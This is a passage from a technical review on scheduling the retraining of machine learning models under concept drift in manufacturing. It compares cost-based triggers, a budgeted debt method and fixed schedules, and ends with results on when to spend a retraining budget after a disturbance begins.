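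The plant also needs old models and the data to test them on. If periods are monthly, collecting seven takes more than half a year, and a plant that overwrites its models has no history to start from. The method can work with less history, but with only two past periods, CARA's cost was 2.6% lower than the method's on the electricity price data.

The regression can capture a steady loss of accuracy as models age, but it has no information about upcoming events such as a change of supplier, which matter more in many plants. A plant could add planned maintenance and material changes as inputs, though it would need several past examples of each to estimate their effect.

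Costs are hard to estimate too. The formula gives every error the same cost, but rejecting a good part might cost $5 and shipping a bad one thousands. Regol and colleagues found that α had to be far off before it raised the cost by more than 1%, and that overestimating the price of retraining did more harm than underestimating it. However, they tested this on the game reviews, where even the worst method cost only 12% more than the oracle, so mistakes of any kind did little harm. Katz concedes that some organisations cannot estimate the cost of a stale model at all, but argues that writing down the assumptions at least lets people debate those instead of thresholds.

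### Retraining within a fixed budget

A plant that cannot put a price on errors may still know how much retraining it can afford. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, keep a running debt for this purpose:

new debt = old debt + cost of any update − allowance per step

The debt cannot fall below zero. If an update costs 1 and the allowance is 0.1 per step, the plant can update once every ten steps on average. Starting from zero, one update raises the debt to 0.9, and another in the next step raises it to 1.8. The higher the debt, the larger the expected improvement must be before the method updates again. The method estimates this improvement from how far the current error exceeds its lowest past level and how fast the error is rising.

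With this allowance, the method was more accurate than periodic updating in tests on two image datasets. Its lead was largest when new kinds of images arrived suddenly, and in one such case it reached 73% accuracy compared with 55% for periodic updating. Under slower changes on the other dataset, it led by only 1–2 percentage points. In Dasari's simulation, by contrast, schedules usually beat triggers. One likely reason for the difference is that the debt stops a trigger from using up its whole budget on early false alarms.

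The retraining budgets also differed widely. Dasari allowed 5–20 full retrainings in 10,000 samples, while Piaseczny and colleagues allowed an update every tenth step, with only a few training steps per update. Their method needs a new estimate of the error at every step, and they say it suits drift that does not repeat in cycles. A plant that alternates between recipes would need to keep the model from forgetting the other recipes when it is updated on the current one.

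How soon a company should spend its retraining budget after a change depends on how long the new condition will last. Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* that a company should do all its training at the start only if the condition's expected remaining time shrinks the longer it lasts. A batch of resin is one example, since a two-week supply has four days left after ten days.

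Many disturbances behave in the opposite way. Suppose 90% last one hour and 10% last 1,000 hours. A new disturbance will last about 100 hours on average, but one that is still there after an hour will last another 999. Training everything at the start is no longer optimal, because waiting an hour avoids unnecessary retraining for the nine in ten disturbances that end by then. Beytur and colleagues assume that data from the new condition are available for training immediately, but in a plant that waits days for laboratory results, most short disturbances will have ended before retraining could begin.
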